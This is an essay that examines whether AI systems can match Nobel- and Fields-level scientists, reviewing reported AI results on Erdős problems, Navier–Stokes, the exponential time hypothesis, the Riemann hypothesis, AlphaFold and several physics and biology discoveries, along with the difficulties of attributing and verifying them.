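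Zahavy's main evidence is that Einstein had almost no data that contradicted Newton's theory. The only known discrepancy was in Mercury's orbit, which drifts by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, a rate at which a full turn takes three million years. AI models learn by reducing the error between their predictions and reality, and such a small error would not have led them to replace Newton's theory. They would have proposed an unseen planet, as astronomers did. Einstein started from what he called his happiest thought, that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Zahavy considers this a simulation of a bodily experience, which a system that has only read text can't perform. He thinks world models, which simulate physical surroundings, are more promising.

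The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Einstein had a serious problem that didn't depend on new measurements. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly over any distance, while in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light, so the two theories couldn't both be exactly right. Finding a contradiction between two theories is deduction, which Zahavy thinks models are good at. Einstein also had a well-known coincidence to explain, which was that objects of every material fall at the same rate. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in twenty million. Newton's theory accommodates it but doesn't explain it.

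Zahavy's point about error also confuses how a model learns with what it can do afterwards. Training reduces prediction errors, but the trained model can follow an instruction to look for contradictions or suspicious coincidences in a theory that fits all the data. Whether it would find the right ones is still unknown, and can't be determined from the training method alone.

The role of bodily experience is harder to assess. Unlike a language model, Einstein had felt himself fall. But physics textbooks already included the fact that everything falls at the same rate, and from it one can work out on paper that a falling person's surroundings would fall alongside her. The sensation may have led Einstein to the idea, or may just have been a vivid way to describe it.

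Leslie, a writer who agrees with Zahavy, adds that great scientists often have convictions that tell them where to search. Michael Faraday believed that God had made an orderly world, so he expected separate forces to be connected, which helped lead him to the electromagnetic field. Einstein's conviction that the universe is a unified whole served him well until 1915, but he then spent about thirty years looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one. One could easily give an AI a conviction, or give each of a thousand copies a different one, but knowing which convictions to keep would be much harder.

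Recent results give Zahavy some support. *EurekaBench* (2026) gives AI agents 26 long research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics, such as working out how an ice shelf flows. The agents propose a mechanism, which is scored on how well it predicts and how many of 306 expected scientific insights it supports. The agents beat human scientists at prediction but did much worse on insights, often because they focused too much on accuracy. A system that adds planets until the numbers fit would also predict well but offer little insight. The agents did produce some insights, though, so they seem weak at this rather than incapable of it. The list of expected insights also comes from people who already knew the scientists' findings, so an agent might get no credit for a good but different idea.

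*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on safeguarding scientific judgement as AI speeds up research, uses the same sketch by Einstein. It says that AI systems now contribute to every step in the sketch, "although not equally well", and cites Zahavy on what language models are already good at.

The strongest evidence against Zahavy would be a successful new theory whose basic assumptions came from a language model. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), one physicist pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and another critic called the work a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory succeeds, it will be evidence against Zahavy only if its basic assumptions came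 from Astra, which will be hard to establish because Chandrasekaran worked on the theory too.

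## Unsolved mathematical problems solved by AI

An *open problem* is a stated question whose answer nobody knows when an attempt on it begins. An AI system that solves one can't have copied the answer from its training data, which is the main worry with rediscovery tests. Solutions are also easier to verify in mathematics than in physics or biology, because people can check the proof instead of building a detector or waiting years for other laboratories to repeat the work.

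### How mathematicians check a proof

Experts traditionally check a proof by reading it. This is slow, and the verdict depends partly on who reads it. First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own unpublished work, used thirty referees to grade 39 submissions, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing answer.

Lean replaces most of that reading. A person or, often, the AI model rewrites the argument as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A mathematician still has to confirm that the code states the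 right problem and judge whether the result matters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Someone also has to confirm that the problem is open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, didn't know about.

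Even a solution to a truly open problem may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to a known method can solve a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to tell whether this has happened.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark Epoch published in September 2026, from 652 open Erdős problems. He picked problems that seemed especially hard and interesting, and a human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. He had criticised earlier claims about AI solving Erdős problems because many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only slight changes to standard techniques.

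Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. Models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. These scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but reach the spending limit while translating it into Lean.

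Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Altogether it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | What Astra showed, roughly | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different totals can be denser than Erdős thought | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | A network that is extremely close to needing only two colours never needs more than three | 6 of 6 |
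| 126 | Adding a set of numbers in pairs always gives totals with many different prime factors | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every branching pattern of a given size | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 describes how fast the links can grow in networks that avoid some pattern | 1 of 3 |

All these attempts cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem. The main run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem.

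Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest of $n$ such numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra showed that it can fall below any fixed fraction of $2^n$ if $n$ is large enough. It first did so in the main run at a cost of $405, so that solution didn't count towards its score.

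The 3% score was soon out of date. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

Google DeepMind had earlier run a proof-searching system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Lean, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements came from seven problems, of which the system unambiguously solved only four. For one of the others it proved only a variant, and for another it settled two of three parts.

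### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the equations can make its speed infinite within a finite time. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so such a "blow-up" would mean the equations had stopped describing the flow properly. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million for each solution.

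On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A smooth outside force stirs a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex then becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. The result qualifies under the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem, because two of its four versions allow an outside force, but the result left open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

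The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort used up to 10,000 AI agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. The computing cost millions of dollars. OpenAI had tried all six remaining Millennium problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

Lean accepted the proof, but mathematicians' checking of it is less complete. The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay's prize rules require publication, a wait of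 at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also already worked on related problems for almost a year, with AI models from both companies. In August, following an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, they proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Scientific American called their proof "worthy of any award in math".

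OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. At first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It has since said that an internal investigation found Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Even a rumour is useful, however, because it suggests a solution is within reach.

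On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blow-up with no outside force. One key step depends on a file of numerical data they haven't yet released, so others can't fully check the result.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of results. It had given a model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly every result came from one agent responding to one prompt.

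If each group solved one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but this is a rough figure because some groups contain only progress on a problem and a group may cover several problems. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI is adding more. People will have to check the rest, which will take a long time. It is therefore much safer to say that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts than that AI solved 722 problems.

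### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October both OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain puzzles are for computers. The standard puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of conditions that each involve up to three yes-or-no choices. One condition for a party might be that Anna comes, Ben comes or Carla stays at home. The computer has to work out whether some set of choices satisfies every condition.

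With $n$ choices there are $2^n$ combinations. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a limit to how much cleverness can help. In their hypothesis, there is some number $c$ above zero such that every method needs about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method as

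$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent is still large, but as a fraction of $n$ it shrinks towards zero, so no fixed $c$ works. The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and use natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for a million choices and still 0.36 for $10^{100}$. The result therefore matters to theorists but doesn't make any ordinary computer program faster. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, thinks it could mean that about 50 of his papers are irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

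Both companies supplied Lean proofs, although OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker version of the formula. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the Computational Complexity blog, hadn't verified the argument but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. The researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have posted simpler proofs, which are particularly good evidence because it is hard to simplify an argument without understanding it.

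Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who has long doubted the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. Some academics object that OpenAI chose the reviewers, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, which also covers results from late November, still describes the disproofs as claims.

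### The Riemann hypothesis

The newest of the famous results, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is also the best confirmed. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a nineteenth-century formula estimates how many there are below any given point. If the hypothesis is true, the real count stays as close to that estimate as possible. On 20 November Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code.

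The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted beforehand. Several proof checkers accepted the argument, including two that come with a proof that they can't accept a false argument. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a separate set of checks.

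The Lean community had confirmed that the code states the right problem, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* claims that nobody outside the team had done so. Clay still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, more because of its rules than any known flaw.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" after he had chosen the approach and worked out a simpler version of the problem. Nobody fully understands the proof yet, including Alpöge. The result is joint, so it can't be scored as Claude's alone.

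### Comparison with the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize

According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that one of OpenAI's October results, an earlier advance connected with the Riemann hypothesis, would be "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had produced it.

Other mathematicians object that solving a stated problem is only part of their work, and often not the hardest part. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Posing a question can also be valuable. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, in his only paper on number theory, but never proved it, so he would have earned no points for it on a benchmark of open problems.

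Mathematics prizes reward both answering other people's questions and developing new theories and conjectures. Grigori Perelman was offered the Fields Medal in 2006 for work that settled the Poincaré conjecture, which someone else had posed a century earlier, using a method Richard Hamilton had introduced. Andrew Wiles was too old for the Fields Medal when he completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he later won the Abel Prize for it. Alexander Grothendieck won a Fields Medal for rebuilding much of algebraic geometry, and Robert Langlands won the Abel Prize for a large network of conjectures that others are still trying to prove. An AI system that only answers other people's questions could therefore match Wiles's most famous achievement without producing anything comparable to Langlands's conjectures.

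Wiles and Perelman also gave other mathematicians methods they could use. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, is 98 or 99% certain that the new Riemann proof is correct, but said of the hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview that The Standard published, that human solvers share their thought process, which is often worth more than the solution. More than two dozen Fields medallists have signed an open letter warning that AI companies' race to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics.

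Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. Calegari agreed that having a proof is now different from understanding it, but he thought mathematicians could work from the proof towards understanding it: "Now the work on RH can begin."

Calegari's position seems more reasonable. A correct proof nobody understands is worth less than one with a clear explanation, but far more than no proof. People may be able to extract the explanation later, and O'Donnell did something similar for the exponential time hypothesis within days. If the Riemann proof contains ideas that settle other problems, its lack of an explanation in November 2026 will seem a minor fault.

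Early signs suggest that AI may be producing reusable methods as well as answers. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that certain formulas, though easy to define, take impractically long to calculate. OpenAI also claimed to have found the best possible rate for multiplying large tables of numbers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of these results use a common framework based on the geometry of tensors. If mathematicians adopt this framework for their own problems, AI will have contributed something closer to a theory. But the claims are very new, and there is no full human review of the first pair of proofs on record.

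### A million weak copies

If a company runs a million copies of a system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of producing a prize-level result, the company can expect 100 such results a year. No university has ever produced that many in a year.

A mathematician who produces one prize-level result in a 40-year career has a rate of 0.025 a year. One copy's rate is 0.0001, so it is 250 times less productive. If it also works at ten times human speed, it is 2,500 times less productive per year of human-equivalent work. This company would easily meet the laureate standard on the discovery reading, but its system would fall far short on the same-position reading.

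The factor of 250 probably overstates the gap between the mathematician and the copy, because we chose the mathematician for her success. Suppose that 1,000 equally able mathematicians each have a 1% chance of a prize-level result over 40 years. About ten will get one, and each of those ten will appear to produce one such result every 40 years. Their true rate is one every 4,000 years, which is 2.5 times the copy's. The real gap between a prizewinner and the copy therefore depends on how much of the prizewinner's success was luck.

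OpenAI's October release doesn't fit the picture of a million weak copies well. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, whether it succeeded or not, it worked for 12,000 hours, or about six years full-time. If just one of its results is prize-level, as Kontorovich's remark suggests, the model would be several times as productive as the mathematician. This estimate is crude, because failed attempts may have taken much longer and three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking isn't equivalent to three hours of human thinking. But it would have to be off by a factor of more than a thousand for the model to be 250 times less productive than she is.

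### Copies that think alike

The calculation for the million copies gives an expected 100 results a year, but these could all be the same proof, because the copies are of the same model.

Take 100 problems and make 100 attempts at each, with an average success rate of 1%. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance, the system will solve about

$$100 \times (1 - 0.99^{100}) \approx 63$$

problems. But if one problem is easy for the system and the other 99 are impossible, all 100 attempts at the easy one succeed and the system solves only that one. A single attempt at each problem would give an expected score of 1% in both cases.

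Epoch's repeated attempts at the Erdős problems are closer to the second case. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts on the 61 problems with repeated attempts. If every attempt had had the same, independent chance of success, it would probably have solved about a dozen different problems. It solved five, two of them on every attempt. The attempts varied in budget and set-up, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that extra copies add much less than their number implies.

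When all six attempts at a problem succeed, any copy could probably have solved it, so the success reflects the model's ability rather than a lucky find by one copy in a million. The successful attempts can also use different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct ones. There is no comparable evidence for Navier–Stokes. The 10,000 agents that worked on it exchanged messages throughout, so they were more like one huge research group than 10,000 separate attempts, and nobody has published a rerun of the whole effort.

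According to GeekWeek, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models produced almost identical disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis on the same day, 16 October. This could be a multiple discovery of the kind Merton studied, though the models have also presumably learned from much of the same literature. Either way, the two proofs are weaker evidence of originality than two unrelated discoveries would be.

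### Failures that companies don't announce

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, has pointed out that companies announce successes but not failures. Solving ten problems would be far more impressive if a model had tried twenty than if it had tried 20,000. When OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, Brown acknowledged that the model had also failed on other major problems. The company didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

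Selective reporting does less damage in mathematics than in most sciences. If a psychologist runs twenty experiments and publishes only the one that worked, the finding may be false, but a valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore treats such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. They show what a system can do but not how often it succeeds. Measuring the success rate requires the full list of attempts, which Epoch provides for its 68 problems and Google DeepMind for its 353 statements.

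Companies could also exaggerate their systems' ability by choosing famous problems that suit AI. This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, notes that people had for decades named it as the result that would signal very advanced AI. But OpenAI's September effort included the hypothesis and didn't solve it, and Anthropic's success doesn't show how many of its own attempts failed first.

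## AI contributions to discoveries in physics, chemistry and biology

Judging an AI as a scientist requires deciding which parts of a discovery are due to the AI, to the people working with it, and to earlier work. Checking the result doesn't settle this, since mathematicians can verify a machine's proof without knowing who thought of it. Attribution is especially hard in the natural sciences, where a discovery usually involves many people and takes years to confirm.

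### King's criteria

King, who built the robot scientist Adam, lists what a machine would have to do to meet the Nobel Turing Challenge. His list comes down to seven conditions:

- Novelty: the discovery is new and important.
- Causal contribution: the system supplies the decisive idea and doesn't just retrieve it.
- Documented autonomy: a record shows which decisions the system made and which ones people made.
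- Evidence: experiments, observations or a formal proof strongly support the claim.
- Independent verification: the result survives replication or checking by others.
- Faithful communication: the account of the result includes its limitations.
- Repeatability: the system succeeds on more than one problem.

A record of an AI's autonomy should state who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, fixed what went wrong and interpreted the result. King gives far less weight to a human replacing a bottle of reagent than to one supplying the insight. He also accepts that combining known facts can be creative if it changes what people can predict, explain or do. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers write down the question, the information available and the human contributions before anyone knows the answer.

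Many laureates would fail this test. Toth, the fictional biochemist, fails on repeatability because she made only one great discovery, and nobody kept a log of what her two assistants suggested. There are good reasons to be stricter with machines, since the companies that announce the machines' successes also sell the machines, and one success may be the best of thousands of attempts. But a machine that met six of the conditions and failed only on repeatability would have done as much as Toth.

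### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what it does. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold's public database contains predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. The other half of the prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

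AlphaFold does very well on evidence, verification and repeatability. Its developers entered it in CASP, a regular competition in which programs predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released, so the programs can't have had access to the answers. It does badly on causal contribution and autonomy. King points out that people choose a predictive model's problem, training data, form of answer and measure of success. Researchers still have to decide which protein is worth studying and what its shape implies about a disease.

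Prizes for tools are nothing new. Ernst Ruska shared the 1986 physics prize for the electron microscope, and nobody thinks the microscope deserved it.

Comparing AlphaFold to a microscope somewhat understates its ability, because working out a protein's shape used to be prizewinning science. Max Perutz spent more than twenty years on haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and shared the 1962 chemistry prize. AlphaFold can predict a structure of that size in minutes. But Perutz had to find a way to see the structure of a large protein, whereas AlphaFold learned from the many structures that he and his successors had solved. If scientific ability is measured by test scores, AlphaFold is far better than any laureate at one task, but like a chess program's rating, that is little evidence of general scientific ability.

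### The gene-transfer hypothesis

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, produces hypotheses, which makes it a better candidate to be considered a scientist. It uses several AI agents to propose, debate, rank and refine biomedical ideas.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested Google's AI co-scientist on a problem that his group had solved but not yet published. Certain small packages of DNA move between bacteria in particles resembling phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The packages make their own shells but not the tails that the particles need to get into a cell. The problem was why identical packages turn up in many different species, when a phage's tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria. His group had found that the shells can attach to tails from many different phages, and so can enter many different hosts.

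The researchers gave the system a page of background and two papers, including their own 2023 paper on these packages. That paper's title already said that the packages steal phage tails. Two days later the system ranked the group's unpublished answer first among its hypotheses. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer. He also thought the other suggestions made sense, and his group began work on one it had never considered.

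The published papers didn't contain the last step, that the tails come from phages of different species, but the page of background strongly suggested it. A good phage biologist who knew that these packages need tails taken from phages, and that tails determine which species a particle can enter, might list ten explanations for the packages' wide spread and include the right one. Ranking those ten at random would put the right one first one time in ten. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had been published, but in separate pieces.

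Combining the pieces can still count as creative on King's view. But the system contributed nothing to this discovery, because the group had already made it. The episode was a rediscovery test in which the answer was unusually well hidden and the question helped the system. Newspapers compared the system's two days with the group's years of work, but the group spent much of that time on experiments, and the system did none. The suggestion that was new to Penadés's group is a better test of the system. If it proves fruitful, the system will have contributed an idea that the experts had missed.

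### Kosmos

Edison Scientific, a company spun out of the laboratory FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. A user supplies a dataset and a goal, and for up to 12 hours the system alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature. It then writes a report in which every statement links to the code or paper that supports it. For the machine's part of the work, this is close to the record that King wants.

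Edison Scientific asked experts to judge 102 statements from three reports, and they found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements about data and 82% for statements about the literature, but only 58% for statements that interpreted or combined results. If a conclusion rests on five statements that each have a 79.4% chance of being accurate, and their errors are independent, all five will be accurate about 32% of the time.

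The company also presented seven findings from the system. Three matched results that human scientists had reached in work the system hadn't seen during its run, such as how cooling changes the metabolism of a mouse's brain. The company reported the other four as new, including one that higher blood levels of SOD2, an antioxidant enzyme, may reduce scarring of the heart.

The three matches make the four new findings more believable but don't confirm them. People also chose the datasets, the goals and which seven findings to present. The developers acknowledged that Kosmos often pursues patterns that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant. Someone therefore has to pick out the results that matter, which is a large part of originality in research.

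### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

King wants the search for earlier work to cover papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other information the model could draw on. The Copenhagen group's complaint shows why searching the journals isn't enough. That search won't find a private conversation with a chatbot, so a finding can be new to the literature even if the system already had access to it.

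Sharing findings with Claude doesn't prove that the findings reached the work Anthropic announced. They could have reached it if someone on the project typed them in or if Anthropic trained a later model on the conversations. If neither happened, this could be a multiple discovery. Dated logs and a list of the training data could settle the question, but Anthropic holds both, so an outside examiner would need access to them.

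Even if the findings leaked, Claude may still have contributed something. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data, and they still had to work out the double helix. How much credit Claude deserves depends on how much was left to do after the Copenhagen group's four years of work. The word "helped" could describe a contribution of almost any size.

### Why experiments take longer to confirm than proofs

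The Lean community certified the Riemann proof a day after its release. Nobody could confirm the claim about SOD2 and the heart from the report alone, because researchers have to alter the level of the enzyme in animals or people and wait to see what happens to their hearts.

Faster thinking saves little time when most of the work is experimental. Suppose Toth spent two of her eleven years thinking and nine growing cultures, purifying proteins and testing mutants. A system that did all the thinking instantly would still need nine years for the lab work.

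A single successful experiment also leaves a good deal of doubt. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and an experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. After one positive result, the probability that it is true is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

A second positive result raises this to 97%, but only if the two experiments can't go wrong for the same reason. If both laboratories bought the same contaminated cells, the second result adds very little. A valid mathematical proof doesn't need this kind of independent confirmation.

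King calls a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under the same conditions, and reproducible if it still holds with a different operator, instrument or laboratory. A result is robust if it holds across a wider range of conditions. He and his colleagues used Eve, Adam's successor, to test claims from the breast cancer literature, with two teams and different cell lines. They found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 claims, but evidence of reproducibility or robustness for only 22.

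Failed experiments are also ambiguous. When Lean rejects a step, the step as written doesn't follow, but when an experiment fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis, the instrument, the sample or the analysis, and it can take several more experiments to find out which. Robots can speed this up, and they keep better records than people, but they can also repeat the same mistake exactly. King notes that existing systems can usually choose only from a small set of experiments that people defined in advance. Adam, for example, could grow yeast strains under different conditions but couldn't have invented a microscope to look at them.

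### Particle calculations

Theoretical physicists can check a calculation almost as strictly as a mathematical proof, so it is often harder to determine who deserves credit for a result than whether it is correct. Physicists use a quantity called an *amplitude* to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a certain way. Physicists had long assumed that one class of amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, was zero. In February 2026 four physicists and an OpenAI executive published a preprint showing that these amplitudes can be non-zero under special conditions.

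Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger, a Harvard physicist, chose a problem that a joint effort had failed to solve but that was clear enough to put to an AI. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer. An unreleased OpenAI model then proved it after running for 12 hours, and the group spent a week checking the result by hand. Strominger says that people might have found the trick the next day or might never have found it.

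Alex Lupsasca, an OpenAI employee who worked on the company's amplitudes paper, calls its result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*, Matt von Hippel, a physicist who blogs as 4gravitons (2026), compares the AI's role with that of a Master's student. Senior researchers notice something odd and get some messy results, which a keen newcomer then tidies up and generalises. One of the paper's authors had done this himself as a student. Von Hippel's comparison seems better than Lupsasca's description, though he complains that the paper contains too little information about the AI for anyone to be sure.

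The group then asked ChatGPT to do the same research for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Latent Space reports that it produced 110 pages in about a day, with new calculations and techniques. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes the result as a counterpart of the one for gluons. This is some evidence that the model can repeat its success, but people had already shown it what to look for. King gives much less credit for reusing a method on a similar problem than for recognising that a new problem needs a different approach.

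Claude had more freedom in a calculation that Anthropic announced in September. Von Hippel had challenged AI companies to solve an outstanding problem in his old field, and he named a few. According to *Some HEP-TH News* by Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude which problem it was most likely to manage, gave it a one-sentence task, and then mostly told it to keep going. Claude calculated an amplitude for six particles to "nine loops", a level of precision nobody had reached, at a cost of one to two thousand dollars. Lance Dixon, a specialist in these calculations, had methods that let him validate the answer.

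Claude's calculation is strong on autonomy, evidence and verification, but it lacks a decisive idea, because von Hippel had picked the targets and Claude apparently used known methods. Still, the calculation cost less than a conference trip, and experts had considered it out of reach.

The clearest account of how a scientist and an AI divided their work comes from Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist spending a year at OpenAI. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid, which makes their equations well defined. This works for the strong force, but the weak force treats left- and right-handed particles differently, and in fifty years nobody has found a fully satisfactory grid for it. In October Craig posted a 123-page preprint on the problem. According to his account, quoted in Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he proposed extending a method Martin Lüscher published in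 1998, revised the plan over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and arrived at an "Astra-led proof". Astra carried out the checks that he and his colleagues proposed.

By this account, Craig devised the strategy and Astra produced most of the proof. Woit notes that, as far as he knows, Craig had never written about this kind of theory. So Craig judged what to attempt and Astra supplied much of the specialist knowledge, which is the reverse of how a professor and a graduate student usually divide the work.

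### The quantum-gravity preprint

The most ambitious claim so far is about quantum gravity, a theory that would describe gravity using quantum mechanics. The usual approach starts with a fixed spacetime and treats gravity as small ripples in it. When physicists make the calculations precise enough, they get infinite answers that the standard methods can't remove.

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a way to quantize gravity without starting from a fixed spacetime. Chandrasekaran takes a "causal diamond", the region that light from one event can reach and from which light can still reach a later event. He solves some of Einstein's equations along the light rays on its boundary, then applies quantum mechanics to whatever is still free to vary. Finally, he joins neighbouring diamonds by matching their boundaries.

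He reports a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. He also derives the known formula for a black hole's entropy, which measures how many microscopic states it could be in. In units where the speed of light is 1, the formula and its first correction for a large, non-rotating black hole are

$$S = s + \frac{106}{45}\ln s + \dots, \qquad s = \frac{A}{4G\hbar}$$

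where $A$ is the area of the horizon, $G$ is Newton's constant and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The fraction 106/45 agrees with a result that the physicist Ashoke Sen obtained by a different method.

This agreement is a real check, since a careless theory would be unlikely to give 106/45. But Sen's answer was already in the literature, so the author and the model could both work toward it. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that explaining a known result counts for less than predicting an unknown one. Telescopes can't test the result either, because for a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the correction is only about 420, while $s$ is about $10^{77}$.

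The preprint has some support. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thinks the work in it would have taken years before AI, according to *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised Chandrasekaran's confidence and courage, but he is not a neutral judge, because Chandrasekaran works at OpenAI as well as Stanford and the company paid for the computing.

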